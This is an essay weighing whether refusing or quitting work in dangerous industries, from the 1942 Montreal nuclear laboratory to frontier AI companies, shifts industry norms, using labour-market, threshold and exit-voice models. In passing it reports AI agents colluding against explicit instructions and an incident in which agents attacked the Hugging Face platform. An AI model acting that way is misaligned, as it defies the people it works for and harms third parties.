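# Does refusing to work in a dangerous industry change that industry's norms?

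## What refusal is and what it might change

Refusal, or ethical abstention, means declining or leaving work on moral grounds. People have faced this choice in weapons laboratories, in tobacco and oil companies and, more recently, in the companies that train the most capable AI systems. A refuser may want only a clear conscience, but many also hope to affect the industry. Their refusal might make it harder for employers to hire, lead colleagues to doubt the work, or make the public think worse of the industry. Sceptics reply that refusal removes the people who would have restrained the industry, or that somebody else takes the job and little changes.

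The physicist Franco Rasetti faced such a choice in the autumn of 1942. In Rome he had worked with Enrico Fermi in the group that discovered, in 1934, that slowed neutrons set off nuclear reactions far more readily than fast ones. He had since emigrated to Canada and joined Laval University in Québec. Hans von Halban, who was setting up a secret British-Canadian nuclear laboratory at the University of Montreal, invited him to talk. Halban and his colleague George Placzek pressed him to join, offering a good salary and the company of some of the best physicists in the world. Military secrecy kept Halban from explaining everything, but according to Ouellet (2023) in *Franco Rasetti*, Rasetti understood at once what the work was about. uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*, by a co-editor of that biography, gives his reply in English as "My answer is NO and it is final!" As an Italian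 in wartime Canada, Rasetti was an enemy alien and could not leave Québec without police permission.

The laboratory went ahead without Rasetti. In January 1943 a Montreal newspaper reported that sixty foreign scientists had moved into the university, and several hundred people eventually worked at the laboratory. *Rediscovering a secret science lab* (University Affairs, 2021) quotes the nuclear engineer Gilles Sabourin as saying that the aim was to produce material that could go into a bomb, not to build the bomb itself. The staff designed a reactor, ZEEP, which started a line of Canadian reactors after the war. No other scientist in Québec knew that Rasetti had turned the post down. He later said he never regretted the decision, so it satisfied his conscience, but its effect on nuclear research is much harder to find.

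### The forms refusal takes

Turning down a job counts as refusal here only if the reason concerns harm the work might do. Rasetti's Montreal decision qualifies, but his decision in 1958 to turn down the directorship of a new research centre for Euratom, the European atomic energy body, does not. In letters reprinted in Ouellet's book, he explained that he disliked administrative battles and feared he would look like the Vatican's candidate.

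Refusals also differ in what they cost the employer and in who hears about them.

| Form of refusal | What the employer loses | Who is likely to hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Never applying, or declining an offer | A possible recruit | At most the recruiter and a few friends |
| Leaving quietly | A trained worker | Close colleagues, perhaps without the reason |
| Leaving in public | A trained worker and some reputation | Colleagues, the press, future applicants |
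| Signing a collective pledge | Every signer as a future recruit | The signers, and anyone who reads the list |
| Refusing a task while keeping the job | One person's time on one project | The manager and the team |
| An institution refusing money | The help of a whole department or laboratory | Everyone at the institution, often outsiders too |

The harm a refusal does to an employer need not match the publicity it receives. Someone with rare skills who leaves quietly can hurt an employer badly without the rest of the profession learning anything from it. A pledge by people the industry would never have hired may embarrass the industry, but it doesn't reduce its supply of labour. A university that turns down a contract is a more complicated case, because its leaders decide on behalf of staff who might gladly have taken the money.

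All of these forms of refusal depend on knowing what the work is for. Pierre Demers, a Québec physicist who did join the Montreal laboratory, always maintained that he learned of its connection with the bomb only after Hiroshima. If that is right, he never had the choice that Rasetti had.

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit), or stay and try to improve it by complaining, arguing or proposing changes (voice). Hirschman applied the terms to customers and citizens as well as employees, and he worried that the first to leave may be the people whose complaints would have counted most. A quiet resignation is nearly pure exit. An engineer who refuses one project and tells the manager why is using voice, backed by a limited form of exit. A public resignation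 combines the two, because the employee gives up any say inside the company but gains, for a while, a larger audience outside it.

### What a norm is

A norm is an expectation about what is acceptable, shared by a group such as the staff of one firm, a whole profession or the general public. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against treating any regular behaviour, or people's private opinions, as a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, for example, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did. A norm can also be in force where nobody visibly follows it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunters among the Ik people went out alone so that no one could expect them to share a catch. They avoided the situation because they still felt bound by the rule. Similarly, if managers at a company stop asking for a certain kind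 of work because they expect a row, an outsider who counts refusals will find none.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has proposed a more exact account, which the same encyclopedia entry describes. On her view, people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe that others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that others think people ought to follow it (a normative expectation). These beliefs are distinct from a person's private view of what is right. A young physicist with doubts about military money will probably take it if she believes that everyone in her field does and that nobody would back a colleague who refused. If either belief changes, she may decline the money even if her doubts stay the same.

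People often misjudge what others think, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. In a study that Robyn Dawes reported in 1972, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Where this happens, a few public refusals could have a disproportionate effect, because silent doubters would learn that others share their doubts. But if organisers circulate a pledge and only three people in a department of eighty sign, the other seventy-seven may conclude that doubts are rarer than they had supposed. Rasetti's refusal could have neither effect in 1942, because almost nobody knew of it.

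Written rules are different from norms. A legislature or a board can change a rule by voting, but norms have no comparable procedure. A company may ban a category of contract while its engineers see nothing wrong with the work. Engineers may also disapprove of work they do every day that no policy forbids. An ethics policy published after a protest is therefore evidence that a rule has changed, but it takes further checking to establish whether the staff now think differently or the work has stopped.

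### Four outcomes

Refusal might change how much of the work gets done and who does it. It might also change an organisation's internal culture, meaning the norms among the people who work there, and the norms of the wider profession and the public. People arguing about refusal often switch between these effects, and an invented example shows why that is a mistake.

A company employs 100 engineers, and ten of them object to a new missile contract. All ten leave without giving reasons, and nobody outside the company notices. The company hires ten people who have no objection and, after a short delay, still delivers the missiles on schedule. The share of objectors has fallen from a tenth to zero, although no one has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, a change that comes purely from who joins and who leaves. The company's culture may change too, because an engineer who develops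 doubts next year will have no colleagues who share them.

Now suppose the same ten publish a letter explaining their reasons. The company replaces them just as easily and finishes the contract just as fast. But some engineering students who read the letter begin to think of missile work as something that people they respect avoid. Professional norms have shifted a little, but output hasn't changed, and the selection effect inside the company is still as bad from the refusers' point of view.

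As far as anyone can tell, Rasetti's refusal changed the first two outcomes very little. University Affairs notes that specialists in atomic physics were scarce and that many were already working for the Americans, so Halban may have felt the loss, but he still found enough people. Rasetti talked about his decision to an Italian newspaper in 1968, and Ouellet's biography of him first appeared in 2000, so any influence his example has had on wider scientific norms came mostly decades after the laboratory closed.

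### Why cause is hard to establish

No one can know how the Montreal laboratory would have fared if Rasetti had agreed to join it. It started slowly, and a recollection published by the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, points to a shortage of materials as the reason. For its first year the laboratory had no uranium and no Canadian heavy water, the liquid its reactor design needed to slow neutrons down, because the American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, controlled the supply of both. Rasetti was an excellent physicist, but hiring him would not have ended either shortage.

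The same problem arises on a larger scale with industries, where refusals also tend to cluster around scandals. Suppose a newspaper reveals in March that a company hid test results. Five researchers resign in April, and the company sets up a review board in June. The resignations may have led the company to create the board. But the story alone might have caused both the resignations and the board, through angry customers and nervous lawyers. A change in the company can also cause resignations, as when people leave because they see that it has already changed course.

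The refusals people remember can be unusual, and retelling can make them more impressive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, recounts the physicist Lise Meitner's rejection of bomb work in *The Physicist Who Wanted No Part in a Bomb*, part of a series with "Heroes" in its title. Recruiters usually got a different response. The chemist Glenn Seaborg told prospective recruits that the project mattered more than the discovery of electricity, and in Mental Floss' *I Will Have Nothing to Do with a Bomb!* he recalls that this "almost always brought them in". The same article lists Rasetti with Meitner among the scientists who resisted the Manhattan Project's appeal. That makes his story more impressive than the one he told an interviewer in 1968, when he said the project had never asked him, though he would have refused if it had.

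Other accounts omit the refusal. *Rasetti à Laval*, an affectionate profile published in 2000 by the physicist Le Tourneux, covers Rasetti's home-made particle counters, his students and his fossil hunting, but never mentions the Montreal offer. One of Rasetti's former students told Le Tourneux that Laval's physicists owed Rasetti everything, yet Le Tourneux could find few explicit links between Rasetti and the department's later research. The effect of one refusal on a profession will be even harder to trace than a teacher's effect on his own department.

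These gaps in the record bias it in both directions. A list of famous refusals makes refusal look more common, and probably more effective, than it was. But thousands of people who never apply could make an industry's hiring slower and more expensive without leaving any record.

Stated motives are unreliable too. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on social norms cites evidence that people who give blood or return a lost wallet often play down their generosity by giving a selfish reason. Someone who leaves a company over its products may likewise tell the personnel department that the commute is too long. Others have a strong incentive to present a career move as a stand on principle. Many people have several reasons, which a survey box for "left for ethical reasons" would not fully capture. Just after the war, Rasetti wrote that the latest applications of physics disgusted him and that he was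 thinking of leaving it for geology and biology. In 1968 he also complained that physics had become a breakneck race against competitors.

### What better evidence looks like

Experiments come closest to supplying the missing comparison. A researcher can randomly assign people to see job advertisements that differ only in what they reveal about the employer's business, then record who applies and for what pay. Because random assignment makes the groups alike, a difference too large to be luck must come from the description. This method works well for measuring the supply of willing workers, but it cannot be used to track a profession's norms over twenty years.

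To estimate the effect of refusals, researchers have to compare firms, universities or countries that had many refusals with similar ones that had few, and measure how much more one group changed than the other. Suppose one company loses staff in a public walkout, and over the next three years military contracts fall from 20 to 12 per cent of its revenue. At a comparable company with no walkout, they fall from 20 to 15 per cent. The first fall is eight points, but five of those probably reflect changes in the whole market, which leaves three to attribute to the walkout. This estimate assumes that without the walkout the two companies would have followed the same path. Staff do not walk out at random, so researchers always have to defend that assumption. If the outcome of interest is a norm, a survey has to ask people both what they think and what they believe their colleagues think, because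 the two answers can be quite different, as the landlords' would have been.

Internal documents can show why managers acted, which comparisons of totals cannot. A board minute that discusses the effect of losing engineers is better evidence than a departing engineer's belief that the board was frightened. However, executives choose what to write down, and many such documents become public only through lawsuits or leaks. Dates are harder to misrepresent. If a company decided in February to drop a contract, resignations in April could have influenced the decision only if the board expected them, and only the minutes or someone who was in the room could settle whether it did.

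## The case that refusal changes an industry

People who think refusal is effective start from the fact that even a harmful industry depends on people willing to work in it. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that anyone helping to build artificial intelligence that might kill everyone should probably stop, and should ideally tell everyone else to stop too. He puts the burden of proof on the person who continues. This moral claim could be right even if refusal changed nothing, but Mowshowitz also holds that quitting while raising the alarm "obviously works". That is true only if refusal hinders the industry or changes what other people believe or do.

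### Labour and prestige

Refusal raises an industry's costs most directly through the labour market. If many qualified people dislike the work, an employer has to pay extra to attract them, and economists have found such wage premiums in experiments. The effect of refusal depends on how many willing candidates remain. Suppose a company needs 50 people with a rare skill, and only 60 people in the world have it. If 20 of them refuse, the company is ten short and must raise its offer, train newcomers or slow down. If 6,000 people have the skill, the same 20 refusals make no noticeable difference.

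A higher offer can cost a company far more than the new recruits' salaries. Suppose it already employs 40 of these specialists at $500,000 a year and has to offer $700,000 to attract ten more. If the existing staff insist on the same rate, hiring the ten adds $15 million to the annual pay bill, compared with $5 million at the old rate. A rich company may pay this anyway, so scarcity restrains an industry only where money is tight or where companies can't get the skill in time at any price.

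The scarcity of workers also changes over time. The organiser JS Tan, interviewed by Blanc (2026) in *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, recalls that technology companies used to give their staff perks and discretion, and often lived up to their progressive values, because unhappy workers could easily find another job. Tan says that after 2022, higher interest rates made employers less willing to spend. Many also turned against their employees' activism and targeted AI ethics teams, among others, for layoffs. If Tan is right, protest in a weak job market can provoke managers instead of persuading them.

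AI agents can increase the amount of work a company loses when a researcher leaves. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), by the academics Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, cites an estimate that agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour. If only one researcher knows how to direct a set of agents and she leaves, the company loses about four days of work, hers and the agents', for each day she would have spent there. If a colleague can take over the agents, the company loses much less.

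Employers also gain prestige from the people they hire. Famous hires reassure governments and attract other recruits, as Halban hoped they would attract Rasetti. A respected person who refuses therefore withholds prestige that money can't easily replace. The physicists who pledged in the 1980s to take no money for Star Wars missile-defence research hoped to use their standing this way.

A refusal can reduce an industry's prestige only if the people the industry wants to impress respect the refuser and hear of the refusal. In a field where a company job is itself a mark of distinction, a refusal by an unknown graduate takes no prestige away. The industry must also be unable to hire equally respected people instead. If five Nobel laureates decline and twenty accept, the employer can still advertise its laureates.

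### Resignation as a signal

Outsiders find it hard to judge whether technical work is dangerous, and many distrust what companies tell them about it. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, observes that when AI companies warn of catastrophe, people can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame or seeking regulation that suits them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, thinks the corporate-plot theories are plainly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Still, companies that warn of danger have to overcome the suspicion that they benefit from doing so.

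A resignation is harder to dismiss when the person gives up a lot by leaving. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that few people would take unless they believed what it implies. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, two months before his equity would have vested (Antonin, 2026, *Good people refuse to do bad things*). He could then point out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value.

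Such a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be mistaken. If a company has 2,000 employees and its work is in fact safe, but one employee in a thousand would give up a fortune over a danger that isn't real, outsiders should expect about two such resignations anyway. One resignation should therefore shift their opinion only a little, whereas forty would be hard to explain as individual misjudgement. A resignation is the strongest evidence when the person leaving knew things that outsiders did not and had no better-paid job or book contract waiting.

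### Speaking and building outside

Some people leave because their job limits what they can say. Fortune (2026) describes how Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent. But employees can sometimes speak out without leaving. Fortune also mentions a collective letter in July 2026 from more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose systems. Leaving helps most when the employer would have blocked the statement and no confidentiality agreement prevents a former employee from making it.

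Refusal also frees people to build alternatives. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that many safety researchers feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see their most advanced work. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible, which would change the companies' incentives.

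This route requires money and, above all, access. Chandar and Frazier note that company staff use models months ahead of any the public has. A researcher who leaves will soon be out of date unless companies agree to share what they know or the law makes them. An evaluator can find a serious problem and still achieve little if no customer, regulator or insurer acts on the finding.

### How one refusal can spread

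Many employees may keep quiet because they think they are alone in their doubts, much as the landlords in Dawes's study misjudged other landlords. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled how one person's action can set off others in such a group. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of other people who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. His main example was riots, but he also applied the idea to strikes and to walking out of a boring lecture.

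His central example, applied to refusal, involves 100 employees deciding whether to refuse a project. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one employee at each. The person with threshold 0 refuses first, which leads the person with threshold 1 to refuse. Those two refusals are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have refused.

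If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first person still refuses, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two refusals.

| People already refusing | Original group: people with a threshold this low or lower | Altered group: people with a threshold this low or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

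Refusal spreads as long as the number in a group's column is larger than the number already refusing. In the altered group, both numbers are 1, so refusal stops spreading. Granovetter wrote the general rule as r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group acting at time t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The group settles where F(r) = r.

The average threshold is 49.50 in the original group and 49.51 in the altered one, so an opinion survey would show almost no difference between them. Similar groups can thus respond very differently to one refusal. A lone refuser may have dozens of colleagues who are nearly ready to follow, and a mass walkout doesn't prove that the staff felt strongly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes an extreme case in which everyone would act as soon as one other person did, but nobody will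 go first despite their strong shared interest.

The altered group also needs only one more refusal to start a cascade. If a second person refuses for any reason, the two people with a threshold of 2 will follow, and then everyone else will. Macy and Evtushenko found something similar when they simulated people who became more likely to act as numbers neared their threshold, but who could also act early or hold back. A little of this randomness let cascades continue past small gaps in the thresholds and made outcomes more predictable. They also note that Granovetter's original work included no empirical tests. His model shows that one refusal could have a huge effect, but it would take evidence from real workforces to learn how often they are that close to a cascade.

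Colleagues must see the refusal and understand the reason for it. Some must also have low enough thresholds to respond, which depends partly on their circumstances. Granovetter expected teachers to have higher thresholds for joining a strike if they lacked tenure, and an engineer whose visa depends on her job is in a similar position. Nobody in the model changes their mind about what is right, but a norm in Bicchieri's sense could still shift, because each visible refusal weakens the belief that everyone takes the work.

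AI researchers had resigned with warnings before Coxon did, but this time key staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the wider public reaction to earlier events that year, including an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In Granovetter's terms, those events may have lowered many people's thresholds before Coxon acted, so the reaction shouldn't be attributed to the resignation alone. Endorsing a warning also requires much less sacrifice than resigning, and a person may be ready to endorse one long before they are ready to resign.

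### Bengio's appeal to company researchers

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped to create modern AI, made the case for leaving in his October 2026 essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The essay addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. Bengio writes that for a long time he played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning, because he believed what he needed to believe in order to continue. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. After ChatGPT was released, he could no longer hold that position, and he turned to reducing the risks.

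Bengio says he isn't judging those who stay. He concedes that they have real reasons to, since insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public to bring about change. But he claims that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He cites AI agents that colluded against explicit instructions and says safety research has lost priority. He also rejects the argument that one company or country must get there first because its rivals would be worse, and he doesn't expect adequate regulation in time.

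As an alternative, Bengio offers LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that its purpose was to put safety ahead of commercial demands. His October essay said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work, and that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people like his readers. So Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation while urging people to leave others.

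He could still be right despite that interest, but his account of motivated reasoning applies to founders as well as employees. It gives researchers good reason to distrust their confidence that staying helps, but it doesn't prove them mistaken. The incidents he lists are evidence that company safety work has been insufficient, but they don't show how much worse things would have been without it, which a safety researcher needs to know when deciding whether to leave. His proposal also depends on LawZero producing methods that other developers adopt, or that governments require, before the race makes them irrelevant.

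Three weeks later, Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, criticised the broader position that worried employees should quit, whatever their role. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander supports working for a global pause in AI development but wants a fallback if that fails. The leading safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasted, perhaps two months or six, and use the time to make their most advanced systems safe. The plan depends on such companies being ahead and having strong safety teams, and he fears that a campaign of resignations would lose both while adding little or nothing to the chance of a global pause.

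Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause probably won't happen, that the fallback matters, and that extreme forms of the campaign could damage the fallback. But he expects moderate forms, on balance, to help even the fallback, though he is unsure. He thinks the world should prepare for both a pause and the fallback, but that this doesn't require any particular researcher to stay at a company to prepare for the fallback.

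## The case for staying inside

People who favour staying build on Bengio's concession that insiders are better placed than the public to bring about change. They argue that a worried employee who leaves gives up influence that no outsider can take over, and that the remaining colleagues become less likely to object to anything.

### Who leaves first

Albert Hirschman came to this argument by asking why Nigeria's state railway still provided bad service despite competition from trucks for long-distance freight. Economists would expect competition to force the railway to improve, but the shippers who minded the delays most switched to trucks, the treasury covered the railway's losses, and managers no longer had to face the customers who would have complained loudest.

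In his 1970 book, Hirschman turned this into a general argument. When an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality leave first, if they can find something better. They would also have pushed hardest for improvements, because they notice faults early and know what to ask for. So the organisation loses its best critics early in its decline, and the people who remain put up with more. Hirschman expected this to happen in public schools when the most demanding parents move their children to private ones.

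The argument works only if the departures do little damage by themselves. A shop that will go bankrupt without its customers has to respond when they leave, but a rich company with a queue of applicants is more like the railway. The people who leave must also be people who would have spoken up, because the organisation loses no criticism when someone who would have stayed silent goes.

Hirschman also made a point that applies more to weapons and AI than to schools. An official who quits a government drifting towards nuclear war is still exposed to the war. He therefore thought a dangerous government might need some of its more enlightened officials to be too spineless to resign, so that a few would still be in office when a crisis came. But he acknowledged that such an official could also resign and fight the policy from outside, which is roughly what Bengio recommends.

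### The threat to leave

The option of leaving can also strengthen the voice of those who stay. Managers can safely ignore a complaint from someone who will never leave, but Hirschman held that a credible threat of departure makes them take it seriously. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, Gehlbach's mathematical version of the theory, treats leaving as a costly step that an organisation's leaders can prevent by changing policy. Suppose a team's departure would cost a company $3 million, and dropping the project the team objects to would cost $1 million. The company is $2 million better off if it drops the project, and in the model, members who have borne the cost of gaining a voice get a share of that surplus. If dropping the project would cost $10 million, the leaders will let the team leave.

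An employee can carry out a threat to resign only once, so the employees with the most leverage are those who are visibly able to leave but haven't yet. They need to have decided what would make them go.

The political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that leaders respond when members can leave easily, but also when members cannot leave, because people with few ways out have more reason to organise. Members are in a weak position between these two extremes. An AI company may well be in that middle zone if its senior researchers can leave tomorrow but its junior staff depend on visas and unvested shares.

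Some evidence on when people choose voice comes from customers. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) found that passengers sent more tweets to the major US airlines when service got worse. Their model implies that customers are more likely to complain in markets that a few firms dominate. Frontier AI is such a market, although confronting a manager takes far more courage than tweeting at an airline.

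### How a workforce grows more alike

In Hirschman's account, critics leave because something has got worse, but the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a process that doesn't require any decline. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises its three steps as attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations hire applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. Over time the staff become more alike, and Schneider believed that the kind of people in an organisation fundamentally determines how it behaves. Someone who refuses an offer on moral grounds contributes to this process at the attraction step, and someone who resigns contributes at the attrition step, though how much either changes the workforce depends on hiring and pay.

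Tests of the model have given it uneven support. *Do People Make the Place?*, an early study of the attraction step, compared people who held job offers from the same two organisations. Those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in their need for achievement, but not in the other needs it measured. Jackson and Chung conclude that some forces push organisations towards sameness and others towards variety. Mixed workforces have more conflict and turnover, but research also links them to more innovation and better strategic decisions, which gives employers a reason to keep people who disagree.

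Schneider was also writing mainly about personality and interests. An objection to missile work is a moral belief, and two engineers with similar temperaments can disagree about it. His model makes it plausible that objectors gradually leave an industry, but showing that they do requires data on objectors.

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared doubters leaving a group to the fastest atoms escaping from a trap. Those atoms carry off more than their share of the energy, so the atoms left behind are colder on average. In one flying-saucer cult, a member walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. Yudkowsky suspected that such a person was more sceptical than most and had been restraining the others.

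On this account, a departure does harm in two ways. It removes a dissenter from the group, and it leaves the undecided members hearing only one side's arguments, so some of them come to agree with it. Yudkowsky suggested that this happened among followers of the novelist Ayn Rand after a scandal split the movement, and on a mailing list where insults had driven out most of the libertarians.

These are anecdotes, and critics have since disputed *When Prophecy Fails*, the book from which he took the cult. Companies, unlike cults, also hire strangers every month, some of whom will bring new doubts. His practical advice holds up better. He urged groups to tolerate dissenters for longer than seems justified, partly because one notorious objector makes milder disagreement look normal. In Granovetter's terms, a colleague with a threshold of 1 will refuse only after one other person has. An objector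 who stays and objects openly is that person, but if the objector resigns quietly, the colleague may never refuse.

### How large a minority has to be

These arguments depend largely on whether a minority inside a group can move the majority. Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired people at random, showed both partners a picture of a face, and had each type a name for it. Partners earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they didn't. Participants couldn't see the rest of their group and didn't know its size, but every group soon settled on a single name.

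The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, regardless of the consequences for themselves. In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 per cent of the members. All five attempts failed, and by the last round an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the ordinary participants switched each time. In one pair of groups, the one that switched had just one more confederate than the one that didn't.

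The researchers use a model to explain why a quarter can be enough. In it, people remember their last dozen or so encounters and use whichever name would have matched most often. If 15 per cent of partners use the new name, the chance that at least seven of someone's last twelve partners used it is about 1 in 1,500. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so with a large enough minority, these rare switches lead to more before people return to the old name.

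The confederates succeeded by taking part. If they had walked out in protest, nobody would have met them and the old name would have survived. But the experiment is discouraging for a lone objector, because minorities well above a tenth of the group achieved almost nothing, and a quarter of a 2,000-person company is 500 people.

Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal and that real customs would be harder to change because people are emotionally committed to them, although in their model a modest bias towards the old convention raises the threshold only slightly. A naming game also differs greatly from a workplace. Participants had no moral stake in what they called a face, and they lost nothing by switching once others had. No manager could dismiss the confederates or pay everyone else to keep the old name. The name was purely a convention, without the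 beliefs about what people ought to do that Bicchieri's account of a norm requires.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is the fullest recent defence of working inside the industry. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, explains why he was leaving a foundation where he had studied AI risk for about seven years. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He also writes that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

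His job was to help design the document that describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its AI model, Claude, not to work on capabilities. He acknowledged a serious doubt about the document's value, since most of the danger may come from systems that disobey such a document, however well written. He replied that a badly designed document could lead an obedient system to do terrible harm, that much behaviour falls between obedience and defiance, and that the document's content also affects other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power.

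Carlsmith then considered the case against joining Anthropic at all, starting with the charge that the company does more harm than good by intensifying the AI race. He judged it good on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A leading developer can study the most advanced systems, share evidence of danger and press for regulation, and he felt worse about the AI landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic. He noted that this comparison has to account for what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which is difficult because many of them might be doing safety research elsewhere.

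He also denied that the question settled the matter. He thought a person could do good inside a harmful organisation if their own work counteracts the harm. But he accepted that, as a first approximation, an employee should expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. Someone who writes rules for an AI's conduct has a plausible claim to be an exception, much more so than someone who makes the next model more powerful.

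Some people think worried researchers should concentrate on restraining AI development, and do so from outside because companies will resist it. Carlsmith supports restraint, but replied that the world also needs to learn how to make AI systems safe, and that a pause would only provide time for that work. He added that a company can support restraint too, for example by publishing credible evidence that its own models are dangerous. In a footnote, he admitted to being wary of any story in which Anthropic does such things at great commercial cost. That admission matters because the world would most need the company to act in those cases.

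He agreed almost entirely with the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety researchers. He acknowledged that this concentration encourages groupthink, makes people reluctant to criticise the company and exposes the whole field to one organisation's failure. He thought his project would go best at Anthropic and saw some benefit in having like-minded colleagues, but otherwise accepted that he was making the problem worse.

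He had prepared more carefully for the risk that the job would restrict what he could say. Before starting, he agreed with Anthropic that he needed approval only for public writing about his work there. He could write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he made clear that he spoke for himself. He still expected some informal pressure and a shortage of time, and said that if he couldn't write as he wished, he would see it as a strong reason to leave.

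A job can also change what a person believes. Carlsmith noted that he had published his main views before joining Anthropic, and he planned to keep talking to people who disagreed with the company. He meant to arrange his finances so that he could afford to resign or to see its shares lose value. But he refused to promise that his opinions would never move towards his colleagues', since his colleagues might be right. This is reasonable, and it means that if he later changed his mind, he and everyone else would find it hard to tell whether the arguments or the job had changed it.

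Finally, people may take Carlsmith's arrival as a sign that Anthropic deserves trust. He said he thought better of it than of some competitors, but his post also listed disagreements, including that he would probably push harder for regulation. Careful readers will understand how far he endorses the company, but most people will learn only that a well-known pessimist took the job. One commenter said the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and complained that he had passed over the option of campaigning for an international treaty. Another replied that he had weighed the same considerations differently. Carlsmith had declined to explain how he compared the job with his alternatives, so readers can't check the comparison that largely determined his decision.

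### What one company can show the others

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Carlsmith left, joined Anthropic earlier in 2025. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he described three things that only a competitive company can do. It can invent safety measures cheap enough for rivals to copy, such as filters that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. It can attract recruits by behaving responsibly, which puts pressure on rivals to behave better. It can also tell the world what the most advanced systems can do.

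Karnofsky thinks many AI developers don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal. He rejects the idea that every company would like to slow down and races only because the others do. If everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow slightly and the world would be worse off overall. He is poorly placed to judge this neutrally, because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and he has a large financial stake in its success.

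Karnofsky draws a comparison with campaigns for farm animals. Campaigners once tried to persuade individuals to become vegan and hoped for legal bans, but they got much further when they asked companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Ten protesters could be enough, because the change cost companies less than the bad publicity. He put compliance with the pledges at perhaps half or more. The comparison supports his view that companies will adopt cheap improvements, but the pressure on these companies came from outside. It may take insiders to invent a cheap safeguard and outsiders to make rivals use it.

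His argument about recruitment depends on refusal too. A responsible company gains an advantage in hiring only if some good researchers turn down less responsible companies. If good researchers would all work anywhere, its rivals would feel no pressure to improve.

### Who changes whom

Critics of staying reply that the job may change the employee without changing the company. Hirschman took this objection seriously. He drew on *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) by the historian James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the State Department and the White House during the escalation of the Vietnam War. Thomson described how the government domesticated its dissenters. When the diplomat George Ball argued against escalation, colleagues made him their official devil's advocate. They invited him to state his case from time to time, which let him feel that he had fought for it and let them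 feel that they had heard the other side, while the war continued. Hirschman observed that a dissenter in this role becomes predictable, so others can discount the dissent in advance.

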